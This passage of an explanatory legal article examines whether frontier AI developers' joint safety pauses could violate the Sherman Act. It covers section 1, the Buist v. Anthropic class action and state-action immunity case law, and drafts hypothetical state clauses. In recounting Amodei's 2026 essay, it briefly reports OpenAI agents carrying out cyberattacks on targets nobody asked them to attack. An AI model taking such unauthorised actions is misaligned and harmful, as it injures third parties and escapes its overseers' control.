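# State-action antitrust immunity for state-supervised AI safety agreements

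## Why might AI developers need antitrust protection for a safety agreement?

US antitrust law limits what competing companies may agree to do, and it has no general exception for agreements with a good purpose. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Four of them, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, compete for the same customers with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In September 2026 leaders of all four spoke in favour of slowing AI development for safety. But a safety agreement, meaning any agreement AI developers make for safety on testing, information sharing, release conditions, pace or pauses, could expose them to lawsuits and large damages. State-action immunity, which exempts restraints of competition that are a state's own policy from federal antitrust law, might protect some of these agreements.

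Developers want to act jointly because a company that slows down alone loses ground to rivals that do not. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, recalls a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked all laboratories to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused, since none could be confident that the others would follow. Anthropic has since written that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A pause on those terms requires an agreement between rivals, and such agreements are a main concern of antitrust law.

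### What section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts read this to cover only unreasonable restraints. A violation requires an agreement, so a company that decides by itself to hold back a model does not violate section 1, even if its customers suffer. Rivals who watch one another and behave alike without any understanding between them do not violate it either, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007).

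Courts scrutinize horizontal agreements, which are agreements between competitors, most closely. They condemn some of these, such as agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output, under the per se rule, without examining the reasons for the agreement or its actual effects. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court explained that courts ordinarily condemn price fixing and output limits outright "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. The choice of test often decides the case, because defendants cannot justify their conduct under the per se rule.

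The per se rule does not cover every agreement among competitors to limit output. In *NCAA*, the college sports association had limited how many football games its members could show on television. The Court used the rule of reason because competing teams cannot offer a sport at all unless they agree on some rules, though the association still lost. AI developers could hardly use that argument to defend a pause, since each of them can build and sell a model without its rivals' consent. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) also notes that courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to types of arrangements they have little experience with, and that argument might serve developers better.

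The Justice Department can bring civil cases under section 1, and only it can bring criminal ones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has only civil powers. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents or enforce their own states' antitrust statutes. Private plaintiffs bring most antitrust suits, and they can recover treble damages, which are three times what they lost. A sign that federal agencies approve of an agreement therefore does little to reduce a company's legal uncertainty. As Felstead points out, federal agencies' enforcement choices do not bind state attorneys general, and a government case can prompt class actions.

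### Which safety agreements carry the most risk

No court has judged a safety agreement between AI developers, so any ranking is an inference from the general rules.

Sharing reports of safety incidents probably carries the least antitrust risk, because companies that tell each other how a model misbehaved still decide on their own what to build, when to sell it and at what price. But a report that includes details of an unreleased model or its launch date could help rivals coordinate commercially. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing arrangement in March 2025. Congress exempted the exchange of cyber threat information from antitrust law in 2015. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some merit in stretching that exemption to AI safety research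 but considers it too uncertain to rely on.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's models, and neither gave up any freedom to release a product. They tested only models already on the market, and Felstead suggests they may have feared that work on unreleased ones would attract regulators. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason, and the parties can limit their exposure to actual instead of treble damages. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not cover an agreement to withhold a model that fails the test.

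Common release standards can fall on either side of that line. Developers who agree only on how to measure a model's ability to help build a biological weapon remain free to act on the score as they like, but an agreement not to release models above a certain score keeps products off the market. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes a softer approach based on professional ethics, in which AI engineers could form a body comparable to the American Medical Association and forbid members to build unsafe AI. Some Supreme Court opinions have applied the rule of reason to self-regulation by the learned professions where similar rules in an ordinary trade would have fallen under the per se rule. To qualify for the rule of reason, the engineers' rule would have to correct a market failure, such as clients' inability to judge an engineer's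 work, and could not directly affect price or output. The paper claims only a colorable argument for rule-of-reason review and does not predict that the rule would survive it. The condition on output looks harder to meet, because a ban on building certain models is, on its face, a limit on what companies produce.

A pause triggered by test results raises the antitrust stakes further. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published the most developed plan for such a pause in 2023. Under their plan, evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and notice goes to the other developers. All of them stop work on similar models. Researchers then study the capability and put precautions in place, and development resumes once models meet set safety thresholds.

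Alaga and Schuett described four versions of this plan, and Felstead asked how section 1 would apply to each:

| Version | What binds the developers | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure only | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's separate contract with the same outside auditor | Intermediate, with an argument for the rule of reason |
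| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | High, with a real chance of per se condemnation |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None, because obeying a legal duty is not a conspiracy |

In the auditor version, no developer signs anything with a rival. Each promises the auditor that it will pause when another developer's model fails, so one company's bad result holds back another company's product. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests would help the developers argue for the rule of reason, but a court could judge the separate contracts by their joint effect.

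A general slowdown would be the hardest agreement to defend. Developers would be agreeing to improve all their models more slowly than they could, which restricts the thing they compete on, without a finding that any of them is dangerous. A pause triggered by a test is easier to defend because it is tied to a particular danger in a particular kind of model and has a condition for ending.

Careful drafting does not remove the antitrust risk, because a pause works only if each participant believes that the others have stopped. Anthropic has written that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The participants also need inspections to catch cheating and some penalty for it. These arrangements create written evidence of who agreed, to what, and whether they complied. Antitrust plaintiffs usually have to infer an agreement from indirect evidence, and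 under *Twombly* a complaint that alleges only parallel behaviour fails. With a verified pause, the contracts and inspection records would give plaintiffs much of the evidence they need. Felstead calls this "the real quagmire". Developers can reduce the legal risk by making the arrangement looser, but then each has less reason to trust the others.

### Why safety may fail as a defence

Even if the developers persuaded a court to use the rule of reason, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) would make it hard to defend the pause on the ground that it prevents disasters. In that case, an association of engineers defended its ethical rule against competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger public health and safety. The Supreme Court rejected this as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of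 the Sherman Act". In the Court's view, Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, and defendants could not reopen that decision for their own industry. Under the rule of reason, defendants can therefore argue that an agreement benefits competition, but not that competition itself is too dangerous. A developer that blames the race for unsafe models is making roughly the second argument.

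Felstead allows that frontier AI may be different in kind because its risks are catastrophic and diffuse, and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. A court might therefore be more lenient toward a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a test. The argument has some force, since bystanders cannot refuse a catastrophe the way a buyer can refuse a bad product. But the engineers in *Professional Engineers* also invoked public safety, and people who cross a badly designed bridge did not hire its designer either. The remaining difference is one of scale, and nothing in the opinion indicates that scale would be enough. Developers may have a better chance if they describe safety in competitive terms, as a quality that customers want but cannot check for themselves, which returns to the market-failure argument for professional standards.

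A company's general counsel has to decide whether to join a safety agreement before these legal questions are settled. Felstead describes this as a decision about whether to risk years of litigation, and observes that the prospect discourages even collaborations that would eventually win in court. Companies could once consult federal guidelines on collaboration among competitors, but the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew them in December 2024.

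### The September 2026 statements and *Buist v. Anthropic*

The question reached beyond law journals on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He was alarmed that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Second, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

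Amodei called some of the useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and asked for government support. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), he wrote that the government would not have to join the companies' talks but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Replies to the essay came the same day. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, reports them as the plaintiffs later pleaded them. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need "to pace the frontier" and committed OpenAI to the first step. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the essay the right path forward and linked it to an industry standards body he had proposed two months earlier.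 On 14 September Altman added that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

Some critics doubted that the companies should have this power at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismissed the industry's call for an exemption as "a ruse". Their suspicion is the usual one in antitrust, that a leading company gains if its competitors agree to slow down, whatever its reasons for asking.

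On 18 September four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California (*Buist v. Anthropic, PBC*). They allege that the companies violated section 1 through a horizontal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products, and they seek treble damages and an injunction on behalf of a nationwide class of subscribers.

The plaintiffs rely on the executives' public statements. They say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the antitrust risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent.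 They also point to private contacts. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, and the plaintiffs allege that a working group had met regularly since July. They do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

Subscription prices did not rise, so the plaintiffs rely on a less familiar theory of harm. They argue that subscribers pay for future improvements as well as today's model, so paying the same fee for slower improvement amounts to a "quality-adjusted overcharge". They concede that the effect has not yet appeared in products, because the alleged agreement dates from September and development takes months.

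The plaintiffs may find the agreement as hard to prove as the harm. Altman expressly accepted the plan's first step, outside evaluators, which does not by itself delay any product, and public praise for an essay falls short of a promise to slow down. Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs more, though how much depends on what the companies were working on. When Levine updated the account on 3 October, all four companies had received the complaint but none had responded, and the court had not certified a class or ruled on any of the allegations. The companies' responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the first case conference is due on 23 December 2026.

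Amodei returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which called a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable. It proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI self-improvement, and described Anthropic's own measures as "voluntary and unilateral". Neither unilateral measures nor legislation raises the section 1 problem, since a company that acts alone makes no agreement and one that obeys a statute does not conspire. But a company acting alone cannot hold its rivals back, and Congress has passed no pacing law. State supervision is one possible source of protection for developers who want to bind one another before Congress passes such a law.

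## What is state-action immunity, and when is it needed?

State-action immunity, also called Parker immunity, depends on whether the state itself decided to restrain competition, not on whether the restraint is wise or makes anyone safer. This suits AI developers because *Professional Engineers* prevents them from defending themselves by arguing that competition is too dangerous, but a state legislature can reach that conclusion and act on it. Despite its name, the rule has nothing to do with the "state action" doctrine of constitutional law, as the law professor Alexander Volokh notes in *Antitrust Immunity, State Administrative Law, and the Nature of the State*.

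### The raisin programme in *Parker v. Brown*

The rule dates from *Parker v. Brown* (1943), in which the U.S. Supreme Court considered a California programme that kept raisins off the market. Raisin prices had soared during the First World War and then crashed (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013). California passed the Agricultural Prorate Act in 1933 to prop up farm prices.

Growers could request a marketing plan, but it needed state officials' approval. Ten growers first petitioned a commission made up of the state's Director of Agriculture and eight people whom the governor appointed and the state senate confirmed. After a public hearing, the commission had to find that a plan would prevent waste without giving growers unreasonable profits. The director then picked a committee, mainly from the growers' nominees, to write the plan. The commission held another hearing and could approve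 the plan or change it. Finally, the growers voted, and the plan took effect only if 65 per cent of them, owning 51 per cent of the acreage, consented.

The plan for the 1940 crop let growers sell only 30 per cent of their standard raisins through ordinary channels. Half the crop went into a pool that the committee sold gradually to keep the market stable, and at least 20 per cent went into a surplus pool for by-products. Anyone who sold outside the plan risked a fine, prison and a civil penalty of $500 for each violation. The price to growers had been $45 a ton before the plan and rose at once to $55 or more. Porter Brown, a grower and packer with contracts to deliver raisins from that crop, sued to stop the officials from enforcing the plan.

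The Court assumed that the same programme would have violated the Sherman Act if private persons had organised it among themselves, but it ruled for the state. The federal government had argued that the Act invalidated the programme. The Act applies to "persons" and does not mention states as such, and its sponsor had told Congress that it reached only "business combinations". Because the states are sovereign within the federal system, the Court would not infer from the Act's silence that Congress meant to take away their control over their own officers. The growers' vote did not make the programme a private agreement, because the state had made the vote a condition of its regulation and enforced the result with its own penalties.

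Under the opinion, however, a state cannot confer immunity merely by authorising people to violate the Sherman Act "or by declaring that their action is lawful". California stayed within this limit because its commission had adopted the plan and the state enforced it.

A separate rule, Noerr-Pennington immunity, shields people from antitrust liability for asking government to act, including by lobbying for such laws, even when their aim is anticompetitive. State-action immunity covers the restraint that the state adopts in response.

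McGowan and Lemley, in *Antitrust Immunity*, use the example of raisin growers to show how much the two rules allow together. Growers who pool their crop by private agreement are liable, but growers who persuade the state to run the pool for them probably are not, and they may earn more than they would from a private cartel. McGowan and Lemley reject the Supreme Court's explanation that antitrust laws "regulate business, not politics", because the harm to consumers is the same. They want courts to ask whether a state is really governing or only giving benefits to one group at the expense of others. A pause law drafted by the leading AI developers would raise that question, but under current doctrine a court would not ask it about an act of the legislature.

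### What each kind of actor must show

A restraint that a state legislature enacts is immune without further proof. So is one that a state supreme court adopts when it makes rules as a legislature would, which is why the Arizona Supreme Court's ban on lawyer advertising was immune in *Bates v. State Bar of Arizona* (1977).

In *Hoover v. Ronwin* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that the exemption covered the committee that ran the Arizona bar examination. Ronwin had failed the exam in 1974 and alleged that the committee had set the grading scale to limit the number of new lawyers instead of measuring competence. The Court ordered the case dismissed because the committee only made recommendations and the Arizona Supreme Court decided on each applicant, so the challenged conduct was that court's own. Plaintiffs could not avoid the exemption by alleging a conspiracy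 among that court's advisers. By contrast, in *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), lawyers who followed a minimum-fee schedule had no immunity, even though the state bar enforced it, because Virginia's supreme court had never required the schedule.

Cities are not sovereign, so they must show that they acted under a state policy. This requirement, called clear articulation, is met when the state has clearly expressed a policy of displacing competition in the field. In *Town of Hallie v. City of Eau Claire* (1985), four Wisconsin towns complained that Eau Claire controlled the only sewage treatment plant available to them and would serve their residents only if they agreed to join the city. The Court found that Eau Claire met the requirement because Wisconsin law let cities choose which areas to serve. It also found that cities do not need active supervision, in which state officials review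 what was done and can reject or change it. The Court presumed that a city acts in the public interest, noting that its officers face elections and public scrutiny, and saw little danger that a city would be involved in private price-fixing.

*Hallie* added, without deciding the point, that state agencies probably do not need supervision either. But as Volokh explains, the Supreme Court held in 2015 that a board controlled by people who do business in the market it regulates needs active supervision, just as private companies do, even if the state calls the board an agency.

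Private parties must meet both requirements, which the Court set out in *California Retail Liquor Dealers Assn. v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980). California required wine producers and wholesalers to file contracts or price schedules with the state, and no wine merchant could sell to a retailer at any other price. If a producer had not set a price for its brand, one wholesaler's posted price bound every wholesaler in the same trading area. In July 1978 the state charged Midcal, a distributor in southern California, with selling 27 cases of wine below E. & J. Gallo's scheduled prices. Midcal admitted the charge and asked a court to block the pricing system.

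The pricing system met the clear-articulation requirement because the legislature had plainly said it wanted producers to control resale prices. It failed the active-supervision requirement because California enforced the prices but did not set them, check whether they were reasonable, monitor the market or re-examine the programme. The Court refused to let a state defeat national competition policy by throwing a "gauzy cloak of state involvement" over private price-fixing.

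California enforced both the raisin plan and the wine prices with penalties, but only the raisin plan survived, because the state controlled its terms. A public commission had examined the growers' plan and could rewrite it, while Gallo's prices became binding as soon as Gallo filed them. AI developers who want protection for a pause would have to give state officials similar control over its terms.

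### When there is no agreement to protect

State-action immunity matters only when conduct would otherwise violate antitrust law. Companies that merely obey the same law have not made the agreement that section 1 of the Sherman Act requires. The leading case is *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986). Berkeley's voters had passed an ordinance in 1980 that capped rents on about 23,000 homes and put a public board in charge of adjusting them. Landlords argued that the ordinance created a price-fixing scheme covering the whole market.

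The Court accepted that the landlords would have broken the law if they had agreed among themselves to fix the same rents, even out of concern for their tenants. But the city had imposed the ceilings and given the landlords no say over their level. Obeying a government order is not a conspiracy, even if many people must obey it and it has the same economic effect as a cartel. Since there was no agreement, the Court did not need to decide whether the ordinance qualified for state-action immunity.

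The same reasoning should apply to a law ordering every developer to stop training at a set capability threshold. Each developer would be obeying a command, so it would not matter that they all stopped at once or welcomed the order. Because *Fisher* concerned a city ordinance, even a city's order should fall outside section 1 without a supporting state policy, provided the city had the power to issue it.

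The legal position changes when a government enforces terms that private parties choose. Justice Stevens called these arrangements hybrid restraints in a separate opinion in *Rice v. Norman Williams Co.* (1982), and the Court adopted the term in *Fisher*. Examples include the wine system in *Midcal* and the Louisiana law in *Schwegmann Bros. v. Calvert Distillers* (1951), which let liquor distributors enforce their minimum prices even against a shop that had refused to sign a contract with them.

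A state can create a hybrid restraint without meaning to. In *324 Liquor Corp. v. Duffy* (1987), New York required shops to charge at least 112 per cent of the bottle price that wholesalers had posted with the state. The rule let wholesalers decide how large the markup would be, although it looked like a fixed markup to protect small shops. Shops usually bought by the case, and wholesalers could cut the case price without changing the posted bottle price. Some wholesalers advertised that the markup would exceed 30 per cent. One shop sold two bottles to state investigators at 18 per cent above what it had paid, and lost its licence for ten days.

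According to a Justice Department brief in the case, New York's liquor authority argued that the state's law did not compel anyone to act together. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the law gave wholesalers power over other companies' prices, which was enough to allow a challenge under section 1. The state had monitored the market and its legislature had often reconsidered the law, but neither had exerted significant control over prices. The Court suggested that a simple rule requiring shops to charge 112 per cent of their actual costs might have been immune, because the legislature itself would then have set the markup.

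An AI law could have the same problem. Suppose a state required every developer to follow whatever capability limits an industry consortium published. The law would then bind developers outside the consortium to terms their competitors chose, and a court could treat this as a hybrid restraint. The risk is much smaller if the legislature or a public agency chooses the limits itself.

### One pause, three kinds of state involvement

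Suppose developers are to pause when a model scores above a set threshold on a test for dangerous capabilities, as in Alaga and Schuett's plan. How antitrust law treats this pause depends on what the state does. No court has applied these rules to AI developers, so the answers below are inferences from the cases.

| The state's role | Is there an agreement between developers? | What the developers need |
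|---|---|---|
| It orders the pause | No | No immunity |
| It approves a pause that the developers wrote | Yes | Immunity, by showing clear articulation and active supervision |
| It permits a pause and reviews nothing | Yes | Immunity, but they cannot show active supervision |

If the state orders the pause, *Fisher* protects the developers as long as they do only what the order requires. A side agreement to stop earlier or stay stopped for longer would need a separate defence. *Fisher* also warned that official control can conceal a private conspiracy. If an agency issued the order, plaintiffs might look for evidence that the developers had agreed on the threshold among themselves and the agency had merely signed it. That challenge would be harder to make if the legislature had set the threshold by statute, because the restraint would then be the state's own under *Hoover*.

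*Southern Motor Carriers Rate Conference v. United States* (1985) is the closest precedent for a pause that the developers write and the state approves. Trucking companies in four southeastern states discussed their prices in private associations and then submitted joint proposals to state commissions, which could accept, reject or modify them. No company had to take part, and any member could file its own proposal instead. The federal government sued the associations for price-fixing. The Supreme Court held that they were immune, and confirmed that private defendants, like state officials, can claim immunity by meeting the two requirements from *Midcal*.

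Developers could copy much of this arrangement by negotiating a pause and submitting it to a state office with power to change it. They would need the legislature's backing, because the Court also said that the commissions could not have conferred immunity by themselves. A state AI office that endorsed a pause without that backing would not protect the developers. The commissions made the final decision on the truckers' rates, so developers who stopped work before officials had ruled on their plan would be relying on a private agreement until then. The case is less useful on how closely officials must supervise, since the federal government conceded that the commissions had done enough.

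If a state passed a law saying only that developers may agree to pause for safety, the developers would not be immune, because no official would examine what they had agreed. California's wine law had the same defect. The pause being voluntary would not itself rule out immunity. In *Southern Motor Carriers* the Court held that a state may permit anticompetitive conduct without compelling it, and reasoned that requiring compulsion would push states towards harsher restraints than they wanted.

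The permissive law itself could still survive a challenge. Under *Rice*, federal antitrust law preempts, or displaces, a state statute on its face only if the statute requires or authorises conduct that violates antitrust law in every case, or puts irresistible pressure on a private party to violate it. The statute in *Rice* let distillers choose which importers could bring their brands into California. The Court upheld it because such choices are often lawful, but left open whether a particular distiller's use of it might be illegal. A law permitting safety agreements would cover many harmless ones, such as agreements to share incident reports, and could stand for the same reason, but developers who used it to agree on a pause could still face treble damages.

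## How explicit must a state law be about displacing competition?

Developers who want immunity for a pause must first meet the clear-articulation requirement by pointing to a state law that displaces competition in their field. The legislature does not have to mention antitrust law or list every agreement it has in mind. But it must do more than regulate the industry or leave companies free to act as they like.

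### When a state is merely neutral

Detroit Edison was the only electricity supplier for about five million people in southeastern Michigan. It or its predecessor had given customers light bulbs without a separate charge since 1886. In 1972 it gave households more than 18 million bulbs and supplied almost half of the standard bulbs used in its area. A druggist who sold bulbs sued, claiming the company was using its electricity monopoly to restrain competition in bulbs. The company replied that the state's Public Service Commission had approved the programme as part of its rates. State law required the company to keep giving bulbs away until the commission approved new rates.

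In *Cantor v. Detroit Edison Co.* (1976), the Supreme Court held that approval by Michigan's utility commission did not exempt the company's light-bulb giveaway programme from antitrust law. Michigan regulated electricity closely but had no policy on light bulbs. No statute mentioned them, the commission had never investigated the programme's effect on competition, and the state's other utilities did not give bulbs away. The Court inferred that Michigan was neutral on whether a utility should have such a programme. The company had started the programme before the commission existed, and it was mainly the company that chose to keep it.

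Four justices in *Cantor* would have gone further and limited the *Parker* rule to state officials, as Thomas Nachbar, a law professor at the University of Virginia, recounts in *Antitrust and the Politics of State Action* (2019). Under that rule, AI developers could never claim the immunity themselves. Justice Stewart objected in dissent that plaintiffs could then get round any state programme by suing the companies that obeyed it. The Court later agreed with Stewart on this point in *Southern Motor Carriers*, but left *Cantor*'s treatment of state neutrality in place.

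A state can also be neutral by letting its cities decide. In 1979 a cable television company in Boulder, Colorado, planned to expand beyond the one district it served. The city council barred the expansion for three months so that it could write a model ordinance and invite rivals. The council feared that the company's head start would leave the city with only one operator. When the company sued, Boulder relied on a "home rule" provision in the state constitution, which gives cities full power over local matters.

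The Supreme Court rejected that defence by five votes to three in *Community Communications Co. v. City of Boulder* (1982). Under the same provision, other Colorado cities could have chosen a cable monopoly or open competition. The Court reasoned that a state that lets cities do as they please has not "contemplated" any particular restraint, and that its position is "one of mere neutrality". A city that used home-rule powers to approve a pause agreed among local AI developers would lack immunity for the same reason. Under *Fisher*, a moratorium the city imposed on its own would probably need no immunity.

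### Permission, and powers left to an agency

The truckers in *Southern Motor Carriers* (1985) relied on stronger statutes, because North Carolina, Georgia and Tennessee expressly allowed trucking companies to agree on rates before proposing them to the state commissions. The Supreme Court held that this permission was enough to show a state policy of displacing competition, although it added that compulsion is often the best evidence of such a policy. It also saw a reason to leave the choice to the truckers. Most would cooperate to share the cost of preparing proposals, but any company that thought the joint rate too high could propose a lower one and win customers.

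A voluntary AI pause would not balance cooperation and competition in this way, because a single developer that stayed out could make the others unwilling to continue. But the Court required only that the state's choice to permit the restraint be clear, and it did not limit its ruling to policies that preserve some competition.

Mississippi was the harder case because its legislature had never addressed joint proposals. Its 1938 statute told a commission to prescribe "just and reasonable" rates. The Court found this sufficient because the legislature had plainly decided that an agency would determine rates instead of the market. The legislature could leave the details to the commission, which had encouraged joint proposals. The Court noted that legislatures create agencies partly to handle problems they cannot foresee, and that an agency would be of little use if it needed express authority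 for every step.

In *Hallie*, the Wisconsin sewage case of the same year, the Court had similarly asked whether the harm to competition was a "foreseeable result" of what the state authorised. It applied this standard generously in *City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising* (1991). One company controlled more than 95 per cent of the billboard market in Columbia, South Carolina, and had close ties to city officials. After Omni entered the market, the city passed zoning ordinances restricting new billboards, for which the incumbent had lobbied. The state's zoning statutes did not mention suppressing competition. The Court still found clear articulation, because rules on the size, location and spacing of billboards necessarily protect existing ones against some newcomers.

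Lawyers for the excluded competitors complained that the ruling would encourage "back-room deals", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Supreme Court Shields Local Officials From Antitrust Suits*. Critics of the AI companies could make the same complaint about a safety law that the leading developers lobbied for. But under *Omni*, an incumbent's lobbying does not make the state's policy less clear.

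### How *Phoebe Putney* narrowed foreseeability

The word "foreseeable" allowed defendants to claim immunity for conduct that a legislature could foresee but did not want. The Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Federal Trade Commission v. Phoebe Putney Health System* (2013).

A 1941 Georgia law lets cities and counties create public hospital authorities and gives the authorities 27 listed powers, including the power to acquire and lease hospitals. The authority in Albany, Georgia, owned one of the two hospitals in its county and leased it to a private non-profit company for $1 a year. In 2010 the non-profit's parent company negotiated to take over the other hospital. The authority was to buy it with the parent's money and lease it on the same terms. Together the two hospitals had 86 per cent of the market for acute care sold to commercial health plans in six counties.

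The FTC sued to block the deal. The federal appeals court agreed that, on the facts alleged, the deal would substantially lessen competition or even create a monopoly. But it found the parties immune because, in its view, Georgia's legislature must have anticipated that some hospital purchases would eliminate competition.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that the appeals court had applied foreseeability "too loosely". Displacing competition must be the "inherent, logical, or ordinary result" of using the power the legislature granted. Georgia's hospital authorities had much the same powers to buy and lease property as any private corporation, and most uses of those powers do not harm competition. For example, an authority that buys its first hospital only replaces one owner with another. The legislature's goal of affordable care also did not imply that it wanted authorities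 to pursue it through monopolies.

The defendants also pointed out that Georgia already limited competition by requiring new hospitals to obtain a certificate of need. The Court answered that a state that authorises one restraint does not also authorise others that are "only tangentially related". Twenty states supported the FTC, arguing that a looser test would force legislatures to say they did not want to suppress competition whenever they gave a local body ordinary corporate powers.

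The Court presented this as a correction of the appeals court and did not overrule *Hallie* or *Omni*. Zoning passes the stricter test because its purpose is to restrict what people may build. But defendants now have more to prove, because it is no longer enough that a legislature could have predicted that someone might use a power to harm competition. The Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court reversed in *Phoebe Putney*, later agreed that the decision had changed the earlier test, according to the law firm Bona Law in *Antitrust News* (2019).

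### How appeals courts have applied the test

Two recent rulings show that the identity of the body that receives a power can decide the case.

In *Cherry Grove Beach Gear v. City of North Myrtle Beach* (December 2025), the Fourth Circuit reasoned that a legislature has plainly contemplated the loss of competition when it lets a city create a monopoly, even if it did not spell out every form the monopoly might take. The South Carolina city allowed only its own officials to set up rented chairs and umbrellas professionally on its beaches, and a rental company sued, alleging an unlawful monopoly. State law let the city give a private beach-safety company the exclusive right to rent out equipment, but the plaintiff argued that the city could not keep that monopoly for itself. The court ruled for the city, relying on its own 2021 decision about ambulances in Richmond, Virginia. In that case,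 the legislature had let a local authority run ambulances, issue permits to others and fix prices, and the court found that these powers covered a monopoly that the statute never mentioned.

In May 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled against the city in *Megatel Homes v. City of Mansfield*. Megatel wanted to build on about 517 acres outside Mansfield, Texas. The state had given a separate utility district the exclusive right to supply water there, but the district had promised Mansfield not to serve the area without the city's consent. Megatel alleged that Mansfield demanded annexation and unrelated fees, then refused to sign an agreement even after Megatel accepted its terms.

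In Megatel's suit against Mansfield, the Fifth Circuit divided the clear-articulation test into two questions: whether state law authorised the defendant to do what it did, and whether the state intended to displace competition when it gave that authority. Nobody disputed that Texas had a clear policy of replacing competition in water supply with monopoly. But Mansfield failed on the first question, because Texas had given the monopoly to the utility district, and Mansfield's veto came from a contract. The court reversed the dismissal of Megatel's antitrust claims and sent the case back.

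Under *Megatel*, a statute that empowers a state office to restrict dangerous AI models would not necessarily cover a contract in which AI developers restrict one another. The truckers in Mississippi also had no express grant of power, but the state commission had encouraged their joint proposals and made the final decision on rates.

### Three possible AI clauses

The three clauses below are hypothetical, and the results are inferences from cases about other industries.

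| Clause | Possible wording | Would it support a joint pause? |
|---|---|---|
| Publication duty | "Each frontier developer shall publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models." | No |
| Approval of standards | "The AI Office may approve safety standards proposed by an association of frontier developers, if it finds that they protect the public." | Probably not |
| Authorised delay | "Frontier developers may agree to delay training or releasing models that pose a catastrophic risk, although this reduces competition. An agreement takes effect only when the AI Office approves it, and the Office may reject it or change its terms." | Yes, as far as clear articulation goes |

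A developer can comply with the publication duty without speaking to a rival, so an agreement among developers is not an ordinary result of the duty. Developers might try to connect the two by writing the same promise into all their frameworks, such as a promise to stop training when any rival's model fails a test. The duty to follow a published framework would then legally require each of them to keep the promise. But Detroit Edison was also legally required to keep giving away bulbs, and it lost because the programme was its own idea and the state had no policy on bulb giveaways.

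The approval clause is more promising because a state office decides whether to approve what the developers propose. Developers would compare the clause to Mississippi's trucking law, in which the legislature left the details to a commission. But setting rates always replaces competition over rates, whereas most safety standards do not restrict competition. A standard might cover testing models, reporting incidents or protecting models from theft. Only a few would keep products off the market, and *Phoebe Putney* held that a power does not carry immunity merely because a small share of its uses could harm competition. The condition that standards "protect the public" does not help much, since Georgia's aim of affordable health care did not secure immunity for the hospitals.

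A legislature could strengthen the clause by providing that frontier models may be sold only on the terms and dates that the AI Office sets. That would move the release decision from the market to an agency, much as Mississippi did with trucking rates, and developers who jointly proposed release terms would have a respectable argument for immunity. Opponents would reply that Georgia also controlled which new hospitals could open, and that this did not authorise existing hospitals to combine, and a court could accept either comparison.

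The delay clause should pass this test because the legislature authorised the restraint itself. The developers would not need to argue about foreseeability, and they would also satisfy the Fifth Circuit's first question, since the clause gives them permission by name. Under *Southern Motor Carriers*, it does not matter that the agreement is voluntary. *Hallie* does not strictly require the words "although this reduces competition", but they make it hard to argue that the legislature was neutral. The developers would still have to prove active supervision, and the clause would not cover an agreement to hold subscription prices steady during the pause or to divide up customers when it ends. To avoid a dispute about talks before approval, the drafters could also expressly permit developers to meet and negotiate a proposal.

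### Does permission to test together cover a pause?

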